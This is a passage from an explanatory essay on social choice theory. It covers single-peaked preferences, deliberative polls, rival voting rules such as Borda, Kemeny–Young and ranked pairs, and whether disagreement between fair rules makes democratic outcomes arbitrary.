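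Black proved that if preferences are single-peaked and the number of voters is odd, the favourite of the median voter beats every other option:

1. Line the voters up by their favourites, from left to right. The median voter stands in the middle. Call this voter's favourite M.
2. Compare M with any option to its left. The median voter prefers M. So does everyone whose favourite is M or lies to the right of M, because the other option is further away in the same direction.
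3. These voters are more than half of the total, so M wins.
4. The same argument works for any option to the right of M.

There is no cycle among the other options either. If we remove M from everyone's ranking, preferences over the remaining options are still single-peaked, so one of those options beats all the others. Repeating this gives a complete majority ranking.

With an even number of voters, ties can make the majority ranking inconsistent. In the encyclopedia's example, one voter ranks the options C, A, B and another ranks them B, C, A. Both rankings fit the ordering B, C, A. A ties with B and B ties with C, but both voters prefer C to A.

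The conclusion of the Gibbard–Satterthwaite theorem also fails when preferences are single-peaked, as Hervé Moulin showed in 1980. Suppose the group chooses the median of voters' reported favourites. A voter whose favourite lies to the left of the median can change the result only by claiming a favourite to the right of it, which moves the result further from the one they really want.

In the cycle among 39 voters, the 13 ABC voters and the 14 BCA voters fit the ordering A, B, C. The 12 CAB voters do not, because they prefer A to B although B is nearer to C, their favourite. If they ranked the options C, B, A instead, B would beat A by 26 to 13 and C by 27 to 12. No other ordering fits all three groups either, because whichever option is in the middle, one group ranks it last.

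Amartya Sen found a weaker condition in 1966, called value restriction. For every three options, there must be one that all voters agree is not the best, or all agree is not the worst, or all agree is not in between. Single-peaked preferences meet this condition because nobody ranks the middle option of the three last. But voters can also meet it without agreeing on how to order the options along a line. Suppose an odd number of voters each love or hate option A, ranking it either above both B and C or below both. A then beats both or loses to both, so the three options can't form a cycle, in which A would beat one and lose to the other. The 39 voters fail Sen's condition because every option comes first for one group, second for another and last for the third.

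### How discussion might produce a shared line

If discussion made everyone agree, there would be no cycles, but large groups hardly ever reach unanimity. David Miller (1992) and John Dryzek and Christian List (2003) argued that discussion could prevent cycles by making preferences closer to single-peaked. People might still disagree on the answer but come to agree on what the issue is about, which List calls meta-agreement.

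*Deliberation, Single-Peakedness, and the Possibility of Meaningful Democracy* (List, Luskin and colleagues, 2013) breaks the process into three steps, using energy policy as an example. First, people discussing power stations realise that the main trade-off is between cost and the environment. They then learn where the options stand: coal is cheap but dirty, gas is cleaner but more expensive, and wind is the cleanest and most expensive. Finally, each person picks a favourite and ranks the other options by how far they are from it. Someone who cares most about the environment would rank them wind, gas, coal, and someone who cares most about cost would rank them in the opposite order.

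Dryzek and List thought discussion would encourage a shared view of an issue because people have to defend their preferences with reasons that others can accept. Even Riker wrote in 1982 that if discussion gave voters a common view of the political dimension, "a transitive outcome is guaranteed", though he expected this only on "issues of minor importance".

### Evidence from deliberative polls

List and his co-authors tested the idea with nine deliberative polls. In a deliberative poll, researchers interview a random sample of the public about an issue, then invite them to spend a weekend discussing it. Participants receive balanced briefing materials, talk in small groups with neutral moderators, and question panels of experts and policy makers. They then answer the same questions again.

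The polls covered 13 issues, including electricity supply in Texas, the British monarchy and whether Australia should become a republic. Participants ranked three to five options on each. List and colleagues measured closeness to single-peakedness as the largest share of participants whose rankings fitted a single ordering of the options. For the 39 voters, that share is 27 out of 39, or 69 per cent.

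| Public attention before the poll | Issues | Average share before | Average share after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 7 | 49% | 63% |
| Moderate | 3 | 31% | 42% |
| High | 3 | 75% | 74% |
| All | 13 | 51% | 61% |

The average rise was 10 percentage points, and all of it came from issues that had received low or moderate attention. Comparing the levels in different rows is misleading, because the minimum possible share depends on the number of options. With three options and no ties, some option is ranked last by at most a third of voters, so an ordering with that option in the middle fits at least two-thirds of them. All three high-attention issues had three options, so their 75 per cent is not far above the two-thirds minimum.

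Participants seem to have done more than converge on one answer, since first choices became more concentrated on only four of the 13 issues and on average became slightly more spread out. On the ten issues with enough questions to measure knowledge, the share rose by 15 points among participants who knew more at the end and by 5 points among the rest. This makes it less likely that participants simply copied rankings from politicians they liked.

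The clearest success was a poll in New Haven, Connecticut, about sharing property-tax revenue between towns. The options ran from full local control, through voluntary agreements and state incentives, to state requirements. The share of participants whose preferences fitted this order rose from 52 to 80 per cent. Half the participants discussed revenue sharing before another topic, and half discussed it afterwards. In both groups, most or all of the rise came during the period that included the revenue-sharing discussion.

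Not every line had such a clear meaning. In a poll for the Texas utility SWEPCO, the best-fitting line put the options in this order: new fossil fuel plants, wind or solar, conservation, and buying electricity from elsewhere. This order is hard to read as the scale from environmental to economic benefits that List and his co-authors suggest. A better fit might mean only that more people agreed on which options were not the worst.

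All 13 issues had a Condorcet winner both before and after the discussion. The polls show that preferences became more orderly, but they include no case in which discussion removed a cycle among the top options.

### How close is close enough?

List and his co-authors also generated a million random profiles with three options and found that a Condorcet winner was more likely when more voters fitted one line. A group can avoid a cycle even if some voters don't fit. If six of the 12 CAB voters switched to CBA, B would beat A by 20 to 19 and the cycle would disappear, although the other six would still not fit.

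However, no share short of 100 per cent rules out cycles for groups of every size. Suppose 50 voters rank the options A, B, C, another 50 rank them B, C, A, and one ranks them C, A, B. All but one of the 101 voters fit the ordering A, B, C. Yet A beats B by 51 to 50, B beats C by 100 to 1, and C beats A by 51 to 50.

This single exception can create a cycle only because the other voters are evenly split on two of the comparisons. If an odd number of voters fit a line and all their majorities are larger than the number of exceptions, the exceptions cannot create a cycle. This helps explain the finding, which Boehmer and Schaar report from earlier research, that most real elections have a Condorcet winner even though they are far from single-peaked. Exact single-peakedness is enough to prevent cycles, but it is rarely the actual reason they are absent.

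### Simulated discussions

*Deliberation, Single-Peakedness, and Coherent Aggregation* (Rafiee Rad and Roy, 2021) presents a computer model of discussion in which participants take turns to announce their rankings. After each announcement, every listener updates their ranking, balancing closeness to their old one against closeness to the one they have just heard. Discussion usually brought the group closer to a version of single-peakedness that allows for ties. But when participants were strongly biased towards their own opinions, discussion tended to create cycles.

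Sahrani's (2025) master's thesis, *Modelling Meta-Agreement through Deliberation*, replicated the model and found more precisely where the results change. No cycles remained when listeners gave their own ranking a weight below 0.73, where a weight of 1 means they never change it. With weights between 0.73 and 0.85, groups that began without a cycle could end with one, though this depended on how the model measured the distance between rankings.

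In both versions, participants respond to rankings without discussing what the issue is about. Sahrani therefore built a second model in which they also exchange beliefs about where candidates stand on several policies. Cycles became rarer and preferences closer to single-peaked. But when Sahrani compared the model's predictions of people's policy opinions with data from a real deliberative experiment, it predicted individuals' opinions less accurately than assuming that nobody changed their mind. The model also made opinions converge too strongly.

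Convergence is also a problem in the older *Nature and statistics of majority rankings in a dynamical model* (2007), where simulated voters adopt the majority view among others with similar rankings. Cycles become less likely when voters listen to a wide range of others, but this is because nearly everyone ends up voting the same way. In the deliberative polls, by contrast, first choices spread out slightly. The models show that discussion need not reduce cycles, but they are weak evidence about how people reach a shared way of seeing an issue without agreeing on the answer.

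### Issues with more than one dimension

Black's guarantee requires the options to lie on a single line. When Ann, Ben and Cara chose spending on both schools and roads, every policy lost to some other policy, even though each of them liked policies less the further they were from their own favourite.

Discussion can also introduce new dimensions. People who see energy policy as a choice between cost and the environment may rank the options differently once someone raises jobs or the risk of power cuts. Politicians who are losing on the existing dimension have a reason to encourage this, as Riker's account of the 1860 election suggests.

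The Australian poll shows how a change of line can disrupt preferences. At first, the best-fitting line had a directly elected president in the middle, between a president appointed by parliament and the Queen, but afterwards it had the appointed president in the middle. Among the less knowledgeable participants, the share who fitted the best line fell from 86 to 68 per cent. List and his co-authors attribute much of this fall to people whose rankings still fitted the old line. Among the more knowledgeable, the share rose from 79 to 88 per cent, so further learning might have reversed the fall among the others.

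### Who decides what the issue is about?

In *On the elusive notion of meta-agreement*, Ottonelli and Porello (2012) argue that agreeing on a dimension is much more demanding than it sounds. If everyone cared only about productivity and agreed on the facts, they would all rank the options the same way. To disagree along one dimension, people need two values that they regard as opposites, such as productivity and fairness. They must also mean the same things by these words and agree on how productive and how fair each option is.

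Many political arguments are about these points. Supporters of gender equality, for example, disagree about whether mandatory maternity leave promotes it. Ottonelli and Porello think requiring one shared description leaves too little room for such differences and puts values that could coexist into conflict. It may also make people who see the issue differently look irrational.

Single-peaked preferences do not require all this agreement, and Ottonelli and Porello accept that discussion could produce them in other ways. People might have quite different reasons for their rankings, even if the rankings all fit one line. The median option would still win, but it would be harder to defend as a compromise on a scale that everyone recognises.

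Whoever speaks first may also have too much influence over the shared view. Rafiee Rad, Braun and Roy, in *Anchoring as a Structural Bias of Deliberation*, simulated groups that started with random rankings and spoke in a random order. In groups of 26 or more, the first speaker's original ranking was at least as close to the final majority ranking as anyone else's in 35 to 37 per cent of runs. The figure was about 8 per cent for participants who neither spoke first nor carried the most weight with the others. Where the first speaker's advantage was stronger, rankings also tended to move further towards the version of single-peakedness that allows ties.

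A chair who chose the first speaker could therefore influence the result even in a group with no cycles. Deliberative polls reduce this risk by using several small groups, so no single person speaks first to everybody. But the organisers still write the briefing materials and choose the list of options.

### One line, several winners

Discussion does not remove the need for a voting rule. *Metric Distortion of Small-group Deliberation* (2025) presents a mathematical model in which small groups discuss two options at a time and report the better one. The Copeland rule then elects the option with the best record in these contests.

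Different rules can choose different winners even when all voters' preferences are single-peaked. The 100 voters who ranked three options ABC, CBA or BCA all have single-peaked preferences along the order A, B, C. B is the median option and the Condorcet winner, but plurality elects A and both kinds of runoff elect C. The choice of rule would still decide who wins even if these voters agreed completely about what the issue is and where each option stands.

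## Can one voting rule be shown to be the right one?

If one voting rule were correct, its disagreement with other rules would not show that collective choices are arbitrary, just as a faulty thermometer does not make the temperature arbitrary. The 39 voters (13 ABC, 14 BCA and 12 CAB), whose majorities form a cycle, are a hard test for anyone who claims to have found such a rule. Plurality and the Borda count elect B. Instant runoff eliminates C, which has the fewest first places, transfers its 12 ballots to A, and elects A by 25 to 14.

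### Cancelling out a cycle

Saari defends the Borda count by asking which sets of ballots should produce a tie. One is a pair of exactly opposite rankings. Another is a balanced cycle, in which equal numbers of voters rank the options ABC, BCA and CAB. Each option then comes first, second and third equally often, so Saari thinks none should gain from these ballots. Only the Borda count treats both sets as ties. Pairwise comparison gives a cycle instead of a tie for the balanced cycle, and opposite rankings do not cancel out under the other positional rules.

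Removing 12 voters of each kind from the 39 leaves one ABC voter and two BCA voters. B then has a majority of first places and beats A by 2 to 1 and C by 3 to 0. A's lead over B therefore came from the 36 removed voters, who prefer A to B by 24 to 12. Instant runoff would elect B from the remaining three ballots, so it elects A only because of voters who, in Saari's view, cancel out.

Risse (2005), in *Why the count de Borda cannot beat the Marquis de Condorcet*, replies that cancelling a cycle assumes the thing in dispute. The 36 voters are balanced in the places they give each option, but removing them takes 24 votes from "A over B" and only 12 from "B over A". Anyone who thinks pairwise majorities matter will say this throws away evidence. Removing two opposite rankings takes one vote from each side of every pair, so supporters of either approach can accept it. Risse notes that even this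 is open to question, since an ABC voter and a CBA voter together might count in favour of B as a compromise. To justify cancelling cycles as well, Saari has to assume that the purpose of voting is to measure how high each option stands in the rankings, which is what the Borda count does.

The disagreement can change the winner even when there is no majority cycle. Suppose three voters rank the options ABC, two BCA, two CAB and two BAC. A is the Condorcet winner, beating both B and C by 5 to 4, but B wins the Borda count by 11 points to 10. If we cancel two voters from each of the rankings ABC, BCA and CAB, the remaining three voters prefer B to A by 2 to 1. A supporter of Condorcet will say that the six cancelled voters had a right to affect the choice between A and B, while Saari will say that they had no collective view to contribute.

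Saari has another argument against relying on pairs. Three voters with consistent rankings, whose majority preferences form a cycle, can produce the same pairwise totals as an ABC voter, a CBA voter and a third whose own preferences are cyclic. Saari concludes that pairwise voting responds to irrational voters who do not exist. Risse answers that both sides can assume that voters have consistent rankings, because the Borda count requires them anyway. The argument is also awkward for a supporter of the Borda count, since we can calculate Borda scores from the same pairwise totals.

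### Votes as evidence about a true ranking

Condorcet offered a different reason for thinking that there is a right answer. Suppose the options have a true ranking, and each voter judges each pair correctly with the same probability p, which is greater than one half. The 39 voters make 117 pairwise judgements. If a ranking agrees with a of them, the probability of getting these votes when that ranking is true is proportional to

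pᵃ(1 − p)¹¹⁷⁻ᵃ.

This is largest for the ranking that agrees with the most judgements:

| Ranking | Judgements that agree | Total |
|---|---|---|
| B, C, A | 27 + 26 + 14 | 67 |
| A, B, C | 25 + 27 + 13 | 65 |
| C, A, B | 26 + 25 + 12 | 63 |
| B, A, C | 14 + 13 + 27 | 54 |
| C, B, A | 12 + 14 + 26 | 52 |
| A, C, B | 13 + 12 + 25 | 50 |

The best-supported ranking is B, C, A. Peyton Young extended Condorcet's reasoning to any number of options, and people now call the resulting rule the Kemeny–Young rule. John Kemeny had reached the same rule in 1959 by looking for the compromise ranking with the fewest pairwise disagreements with the voters' own rankings. Risse treats the agreement between these approaches as evidence that the rule is reasonable, but not that it is the only reasonable one.

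The evidence for B is modest even if the model is right. If voters judge 60 per cent of pairs correctly and all six rankings were equally likely beforehand, the ranking B, C, A has about a 61 per cent chance of being the true one, and A, B, C has a 27 per cent chance.

The same model can also support the Borda count. Risse reports Young's result that when p is close to one half, the Borda winner is the single option most likely to be best. To find the chance that B is best, we add up the chances of all the rankings that put B first. Half of these put A above C and half put C above A, so votes between A and C cancel out when p is close to one half. That leaves only the votes for B against each rival, which add up to its Borda score.

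For the 55 voters whose ballots elected five different winners, the ranking most likely to be correct puts E, the Condorcet winner, first. But if those voters are only slightly more reliable than a coin toss, D is most likely to be the best option. The model therefore cannot settle the dispute between Condorcet and Borda until we know how reliable voters are and decide whether we want the ranking most likely to be correct or the option most likely to be best.

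Which rule comes closest to the truth also depends on what kind of mistakes voters make. In *Designing Rules to Pick a Rule*, Berker, Armstrong and colleagues (2025) generated artificial rankings from two standard models of voter error. The Kemeny–Young rule came closest to the truth under one model, but a different rule did so under the other. They also point out that treating votes as error-prone estimates of a correct ranking may be mistaken where people have legitimate differences of opinion, such as how hot they like their porridge.

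### Condorcet methods disagree in cycles

The Kemeny–Young rule is a Condorcet method, meaning that it elects the Condorcet winner whenever there is one. Other Condorcet methods can differ from it only when there is no such winner. For the 39 voters, the main Condorcet methods all elect B because they disregard the narrowest win in the cycle, A's 11-vote lead over B, but these methods can disagree when there are four options.

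In an example from Aazami and Bray (2025), in *p-Orderings*, A beats C by 11 votes, C beats D by 9, D beats A by 7, B beats C by 5, B beats D by 3, and A beats B by 1. Four Condorcet methods split evenly between A and B:

| Method | How it works | Winner |
|---|---|---|
| Ranked pairs | Accepts majority wins from largest to smallest, skipping any that would complete a cycle | A |
| Kemeny–Young | Chooses the ranking that overrides the smallest total of winning margins | A |
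| Minimax | Elects the option whose worst defeat is smallest | B |
| Schulze | Compares chains of wins, each as strong as its weakest win | B |

Ranked pairs accepts A over C and C over D, so it has to skip D's 7-vote win over A. It accepts all the other wins, which gives the ranking A, B, C, D. Kemeny–Young gives the same ranking, because breaking the cycles any other way would mean overriding wins with a larger total margin. Minimax elects B, whose only defeat is by one vote. The Schulze method also ranks B above A. B has a chain of wins to A through C and D, and the weakest of them is by 5 votes, while A's only chain to B is its direct one-vote win. A's supporters can point to its win over B, but B's supporters can reply that A lost to D by a much larger margin.

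Aazami and Bray also show that ranked pairs and Kemeny–Young belong to a single family of rules. For each ranking, we take the margins of the majority wins it overrides, raise each to some power p and add the results. We then choose the ranking with the smallest total. (This p is unrelated to the reliability of voters.) Suppose one ranking overrides wins by 10 and 2, and another overrides wins by 5 and 8. When p is 1, the rule is Kemeny–Young and the totals are 12 and 13, so the first ranking is better. When p is 2, the totals are 104 and 89, so the second is better. For large enough p, each margin outweighs all the smaller ones combined and the rule becomes ranked pairs, provided that no two margins are equal and none is zero. As p approaches zero, only the number of overridden wins matters. The 39 voters then produce a three-way tie, because each of ABC, BCA and CAB overrides just one win.

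Aazami and Bray prove that the only continuous way to weigh margins is to raise them to a power, if three conditions hold: multiplying every margin by the same number does not change the ranking, a larger margin never counts for less than a smaller one, and a margin's weight depends only on its size. This leaves only the exponent to choose, and the conditions give no reason to prefer one exponent to another.

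Todd and Volić compared Condorcet methods on the 16 real elections in their collection that had no Condorcet winner. Minimax, ranked pairs and Schulze always agreed, apart from ties. Their own rule, BallotRank, chose the same winner in only six. This disagreement may be partly due to how they measured the size of a win. In Minneapolis, they list Worlobah as the winner under the three older methods. But by the margins they print, Arab's only defeat was narrower than Worlobah's, so all three methods should elect Arab, as BallotRank does. In the Aberdeenshire ward, they list Sam Payne, who lost by 70 votes, although another candidate in the cycle lost by only 9. Perhaps they measured each win by the winner's votes instead of the margin, which can rank the wins differently when many ballots are incomplete. If so, people who agree on ranked pairs still have to agree on how to measure a win.

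### Is the independence condition reasonable?

Like the Borda count, Kemeny–Young violates Arrow's independence condition. Kemeny–Young ranks B above A for the 39 voters, but it would rank A above B if they all moved C to the bottom of their rankings, even though nobody had changed their mind about A and B. Supporters of either rule therefore have a reason to question the condition.

According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Mackie argues that the condition owes much of its appeal to an ambiguity in the word "irrelevant". In the 2000 US presidential election, voters' opinions of Abraham Lincoln were clearly irrelevant to a choice between George W. Bush and Al Gore. But the condition also excludes their opinions of Ralph Nader, who was on the ballot. Arrow defended the condition partly by arguing that nobody can observe preferences about unavailable options. That argument gives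 no reason to ignore preferences about Nader, which were as easy to observe as any others.

Mackie also uses a version of the drinks reception in which the business school is first joined by four lawyers, who rank coffee first and beer second. Beer wins the Borda count by 41 points to 40. When the teetotal theologians replace the lawyers, the vote between beer and coffee is still 5 to 4, so a rule that uses only the votes on this pair must give the same result as before. Under the Borda count, coffee now wins, and Mackie thinks this is the better result.

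Dowding replies that the Borda count only counts the drinks the theologians rank above beer, not how strongly they dislike it, and the organiser's longer list was enough to make beer win. The philosopher Michael Dummett, whom Risse quotes, defends the Borda count as a rough measure of strength of preference that becomes less crude with more options. The reception is a difficult case for this defence, because the longer list gave a worse measure of what the theologians cared about. Dowding thinks we sympathise with them because people who do not drink alcohol deserve special consideration. He also thinks a right to a soft drink would protect them better than any voting rule.

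Saari's objection to independence is more general. Voters have consistent rankings of all the options, but a rule that must settle each pair separately cannot use that consistency. In Saari's view, this explains Arrow's theorem, and the remedy is to let the rule use more of each ranking. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia, the economist Marc Fleurbaey gives another example of useful information that independence excludes. If Ann and Bob divide some fruit, one test of fairness is whether either would prefer the other's share. To apply it, we have to know how they feel about swapping shares, even when the swapped division is not one of the two being compared.

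The political scientist Iain McLean defends independence because giving it up leads to "gross manipulability". The Borda count is easy to manipulate, but the Gibbard–Satterthwaite theorem means that hardly any other rule escapes manipulation altogether. McLean's argument is therefore a reason to compare how easily people can manipulate each rule in practice. The objections to independence seem strong enough that violating it should not disqualify a rule, but they do not identify the right rule because many rules violate it.

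### Using strength of preference

A ranking does not show whether a voter finds two options almost equally good or worlds apart. Score voting asks for this information directly by having voters give each option a number, and it elects the option with the highest total. Suppose each of the 39 voters gives 10 points to their favourite and 0 to their last choice. Any option can win, depending on how they rate their middle choice:

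| Points for the middle choice from ABC, BCA and CAB voters | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1, 1, 9 | 238 | 153 | 134 |
| 9, 1, 1 | 142 | 257 | 134 |
| 1, 9, 1 | 142 | 153 | 246 |

If these scores measure real differences in strength, the rankings leave out something important, and rules that use only rankings are bound to make mistakes. But it is hard to know whether 9 points from one voter means the same as 9 points from another. Arrow thought that adding different people's utilities made no sense. Amartya Sen later extended Arrow's framework to include measurements of strength, and proved that the impossibility remains unless we can also compare these measurements between people. Without such comparisons, we could double one person's numbers without changing their meaning, but this could change which option has the highest total.

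A scale from 0 to 10 avoids this problem only by assumption. If everyone uses the whole scale, the gap between best and worst options counts the same for every voter, even if one would lose a home and another would be mildly disappointed. The scores therefore don't measure how much voters care, though we might defend them as a fair way to give voters equal influence.

Michel Balinski and Rida Laraki proposed majority judgement, which avoids adding numbers. Voters grade each option in words such as "good" or "poor", the option with the highest median grade wins, and a further procedure breaks ties. An option's median depends only on its own grades, so other options cannot affect it unless they change how people grade. The Stanford Encyclopedia shows that ranking options by their median grades meets all of Arrow's conditions once we restate them for grades. Late in life, Arrow acknowledged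 that his theorem did not cover graded ballots.

However, voters have to mean roughly the same thing by each grade. Suppose all 39 voters call their favourite good, their middle choice acceptable and their last choice poor. Every option then has a median of acceptable. If the 12 CAB voters instead call C excellent and A good, A's median rises to good and A wins, although nobody has changed their ranking. Those 12 may like A more than other voters like their middle choices, or they may just grade more leniently. Michael Morreau showed that if voters' standards can differ without limit, grades contain no more information than rankings, and a result much like Arrow's applies again. Rating methods therefore work best where people share a standard, as experienced examiners might, but it is harder to know whether millions of voters do.

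### Choosing a rule by another rule

A group that cannot prove which rule is right could vote on which one to use. But Berker and colleagues cite research in which voters preferred rules that helped their candidate, and they note that even social choice theorists do not agree on the best rule. If the 39 voters know the profile and care only about the result, the cycle among the options becomes a cycle among the rules. The Borda count would elect B and instant runoff would elect A, so instant runoff would win a vote between the two rules by 25 to 14. A fixed agenda in which C enters last would elect C, so it would beat instant runoff by 26 to 13, but it would lose to the Borda count by 27 to 12.

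The group could adopt a rule for choosing between rules, but then it would need a way to choose that rule, and so on without end. One way to stop this regress is to agree on a test that does not ask voters which rule they like. Berker and colleagues propose a test based on consistency:

1. Choose a set of acceptable rules that treat voters alike and options alike.
2. Split the voters at random into two groups.
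3. Apply each rule to both groups, and count the pairs of options that the two resulting rankings put in opposite orders. Pairs that are tied in either ranking count as half a disagreement.
4. Repeat this with many random splits, and use the rule with the lowest average disagreement.

The idea comes partly from peer review. In 2014 and 2021, the organisers of the NeurIPS conference had two panels judge the same papers, and the panels disagreed about more than half of the accepted ones. People took this as a sign that the decisions were arbitrary, since they depended on which reviewers read a paper. A rule that gives similar results for different samples of voters reduces this kind of arbitrariness.

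Berker and colleagues applied the test to 25 instant-runoff elections in US cities between 2008 and 2012, with 4 to 25 candidates each. In 21 of them, at least one rule gave the same ranking for both halves in every split they tried, but it was not always the same rule. Instant runoff was the least consistent rule in some elections. But the test compares complete rankings, so a rule can do badly by changing the order of minor candidates even if it always elects the same winner.

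Consistency is good evidence of accuracy in some settings. In the artificial data with a known true ranking, the most consistent rule also came closest to the truth. But a rule can be consistent and wrong. Suppose we replace each of the 55 voters with 100,000 people who share that voter's ranking. Random halves of this electorate would almost always agree that A wins under plurality, D under the Borda count and E by pairwise comparison. All three rules would have nearly perfect consistency scores, so the test would give us almost no reason to choose between them.

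The test also faces impossibility results of its own. Berker and colleagues consider three conditions for any method of choosing a rule from the ballots:

- If every voter turns their ballot upside down, the chosen positional rule should turn upside down too. A rule that counts first places should give way to one that counts last places.
- If only first places contain any information, because all orders of the other options are equally common below them, the method should choose plurality.
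- If two groups of voters each lead to the same rule, combining the groups should lead to that rule as well.

They prove that no method that treats voters alike can meet all three conditions, and their own method fails the last. They also prove that any method meeting the condition about upside-down ballots can make an option finish lower because voters have moved it up. This can happen even if none of the available rules has that flaw, because the extra support may change which rule the method selects. In their experiments, such failures were rare.

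A group might still find it easier to agree on consistency than on the Borda count or instant runoff, and that agreement would stop the regress in practice. But the group would have to decide which rules to include and how to measure disagreement between two rankings, and anyone who could predict the results of those decisions would have a reason to argue about them too.

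## If fair rules disagree, does it follow that the outcome is arbitrary?

Suppose the 55 voters whose ballots produced five different winners under different rules never find a rule they can prove correct. Whoever wins, another defensible rule would have elected somebody else. Riker infers that the choice is arbitrary, but by the same reasoning, many results that people accept without complaint would be arbitrary too.

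Football leagues used to award two points for a win and one for a draw, and most now award three for a win. Suppose one team finishes the season with ten wins and four defeats, and another with eight wins, five draws and one defeat. Under the old system, the second team wins the title by 21 points to 20. Under the new one, the first team wins it by 30 to 29. Nobody can prove that either system is the correct measure of a good season. But if someone calls the title arbitrary, the champions can reply that the league announced the points system before the first match and applied it to every team.

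### Rules fixed in advance

By the same argument, a fair voting rule fixed in advance can justify its outcome even if another fair rule would have produced a different one. In *Democracy and Social Choice*, Risse (2003) defends what he calls the multiplicity thesis, that different decision methods can be reasonable in the same circumstances. Some people will therefore lose who would have won under an equally reasonable method. Risse accepts this, but denies that it undermines the common justifications of democracy.

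Riker has a good answer to the procedural argument, because he could accept all of it and still reject populism. A fair rule gives the losers a reason to obey a law without giving them a reason to believe that the people wanted it, just as a points system settles which team earned the title without settling which team is better.

Fairness alone would also justify implausible procedures. Mackie reports some that the philosopher David Estlund describes, which are deliberately implausible but fair to everyone. A group could choose at random among all the options, or among those that still have some support after full discussion, or it could pick one person at random to decide. With the 55 voters, picking one person would elect A about a third of the time. Mackie thinks a democratic rule needs equal votes and also what he calls centrality, which means choosing whatever is closest to the choices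 of the most individuals. He suggests that people who did not know which voter they would turn out to be would want both.

Centrality excludes lotteries, but it does not settle the dispute between the main rules, which locate the centre differently. A rule that stays in force for decades also favours the same kinds of candidate each time. Plurality and instant runoff disadvantage compromise candidates with few first-choice votes, so people who like such candidates can keep losing for the same reason. This disadvantage is smaller because the main rules usually agree in real elections, but it is still a reasonable ground for wanting a different rule.

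### Choosing a rule to get a result

An announced rule reassures the losers only if nobody chose the rule to make them lose. An official who sees the 55 ballots before announcing one of the five rules has in effect chosen the winner, and would have argued for a different rule if they had favoured another candidate.

Announcing the rule early does not prevent people from using it to control the result if they can already foresee the ballots. Suppose A's supporters control the rules committee, and accurate polls a year before the vote show that A would win under plurality. They can then adopt plurality. They have controlled the result if they would have adopted a different rule had the polls shown that another candidate would win under plurality.

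In a 1978 article, Charles Plott and Michael Levine discussed how they had similarly used an agenda to manipulate a flying club's decision about which plane to buy. Dowding criticises Mackie for setting the case aside as distasteful when it is a clear example of successful manipulation. Dowding also thinks it shows how much a manipulator gains from knowing things that the other members do not.

But a result can be defensible even if someone chose the rule for selfish reasons. If E's supporters foresee the ballots and push through pairwise comparison, they have controlled the outcome. They can still defend E's victory by pointing out that E beats every other option, and that argument would be just as good if somebody else had chosen the rule.

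A group can make this kind of control harder. The earlier it fixes a rule and the more elections the rule covers, the less anyone can know about whom the rule will help. The group can also require broad agreement to change the rule. Mackie recommends equal access to the agenda, so that the losers can propose an option the chair left out.

### Votes as judgements about the common good

The procedural argument gives up the claim that voting discovers what the people want, but other critics of Riker try to keep it. Riker assumes that a populist must define the people's will as whatever the vote produces, so two rules with different results would give the people two wills. The legal philosopher Jules Coleman and the political scientist John Ferejohn replied in 1986 that a populist need not accept this definition. As Mackie recounts their argument, the general will can be independent of the vote,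 and the vote can be imperfect evidence of it.

According to Schwartzberg's *Epistemic Democracy and Its Challenges* (2015), the philosopher Joshua Cohen was the discussant for Coleman's paper. Cohen published a similar view the same year. He treats a vote as a judgement about what would best serve the common good, so voters can be wrong.

Disagreement between rules then looks much less alarming. If three surveyors measure a field as 100, 101 and 111 metres long, the median is 101 and the average is 104. The field still has a length, and both figures are estimates of it. The gap between them suggests that the estimates are imprecise.

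Condorcet's jury theorem shows that votes can be very good evidence of which of two options is right. If each voter judges independently and has a 55 per cent chance of being right, a majority of 101 voters is right about 84 per cent of the time, and a majority of 1,001 is right over 99.9 per cent of the time. But if each voter has only a 45 per cent chance, a majority of 101 is right about 16 per cent of the time. The votes must also be independent, because if everyone copies the same newspaper, a thousand votes are no better evidence than one.

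Cohen therefore considers the institutions around the vote. Citizens may know what would serve the common good and still be tempted to vote for their private interest. He suggests this could be a reason to put some matters, such as basic rights, beyond simple majority rule. Mackie adds that independent judgement depends partly on public education and on who owns the media.

Mackie once thought this reply defeated Riker, but later changed his mind. Riker could admit that the common good exists and that voters judge it well, and still deny that anyone can recover their judgements from a manipulated vote. To answer Riker, we need evidence about how often manipulation and cycles occur, which Cohen's argument does not supply.

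Accuracy may also not be what we want from a vote. Mackie imagines a difficult issue on which most voters are reasonably mistaken and a small minority is right by luck. He would not want a voting rule to overturn the majority, since respecting citizens as equals means accepting their errors too. Some issues may also have no correct answer. In those cases, Coleman and Ferejohn think it doesn't matter that voting rules fail to find one, because what people need is to agree on a convention, such as which side of the road to drive on.

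### When several options remain

Risse distinguishes having several reasonable methods from indeterminacy, which means having no recommendation at all. Majority votes on each pair are indeterminate when they produce a cycle. The Borda count and the Kemeny–Young rule always produce a recommendation, though it is sometimes a tie. A group that knows of several reasonable rules therefore has plenty of recommendations but needs a way to choose between them.

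Richard Pildes and Elizabeth Anderson argued in 1990 that even a cycle need not trouble a group. In one of their examples, a town must cut funding for its schools, fire service or police, and there are weighty but very different reasons for protecting each. They think any choice can be rational as long as it is not clearly and significantly worse than the others. Mackie replies with this profile:

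| Number of voters | First | Second | Third |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | X | Y | Z |
| 49 | Z | X | Y |
| 49 | Y | Z | X |

If X beats Y by 50 to 49, Y beats Z by 50 to 49, and Z beats X by 98 to 1, every option loses to another, but it would be absurd to treat the three as equally good. The Borda count gives Z 147 points, Y 99 and X 51. The Kemeny–Young rule gives a tie between the rankings Z, X, Y and Y, Z, X, which each agree with 197 of the voters' pairwise judgements, although Mackie says that it elects Z. Both rankings put Z above X. So there is room for argument about Y and Z, but there is hardly any case for X.

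### Giving reasons for a choice

In their 2014 book, *Social Choice and Legitimacy*, John Patty and Elizabeth Penn argue that governing involves trade-offs between conflicting goals, and that a legitimate government must be able to explain the trade-offs it makes. They think a government can always explain at least one choice, but not every possible choice.

For example, suppose the standard is majority preference. The 39 voters have a cycle in which A beats B, B beats C and C beats A. Suppose there is also a fourth option, D, which everybody ranks immediately below A. If the group chooses A, someone can object that C beats it. The group can reply that B beats C, and A beats B. If the group chooses D, someone can object that A beats it. To reply in the same way, the group would need an option that beats A but loses to D. Only C beats A, and C also beats D, so the group can defend A in this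 way but not D.

Such a defence can be very weak, however. If Mackie's 99 voters choose X, 98 of them can ask why they did not get Z. They can be given the same kind of reply, that Y beats Z and X beats Y, but each of those wins is by a single vote. A standard that considers the size of each majority would reject that reply. So the value of an explanation depends on the standard it relies on, and people who prefer different voting rules may disagree about that standard too.

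### Can cycles protect the losers?

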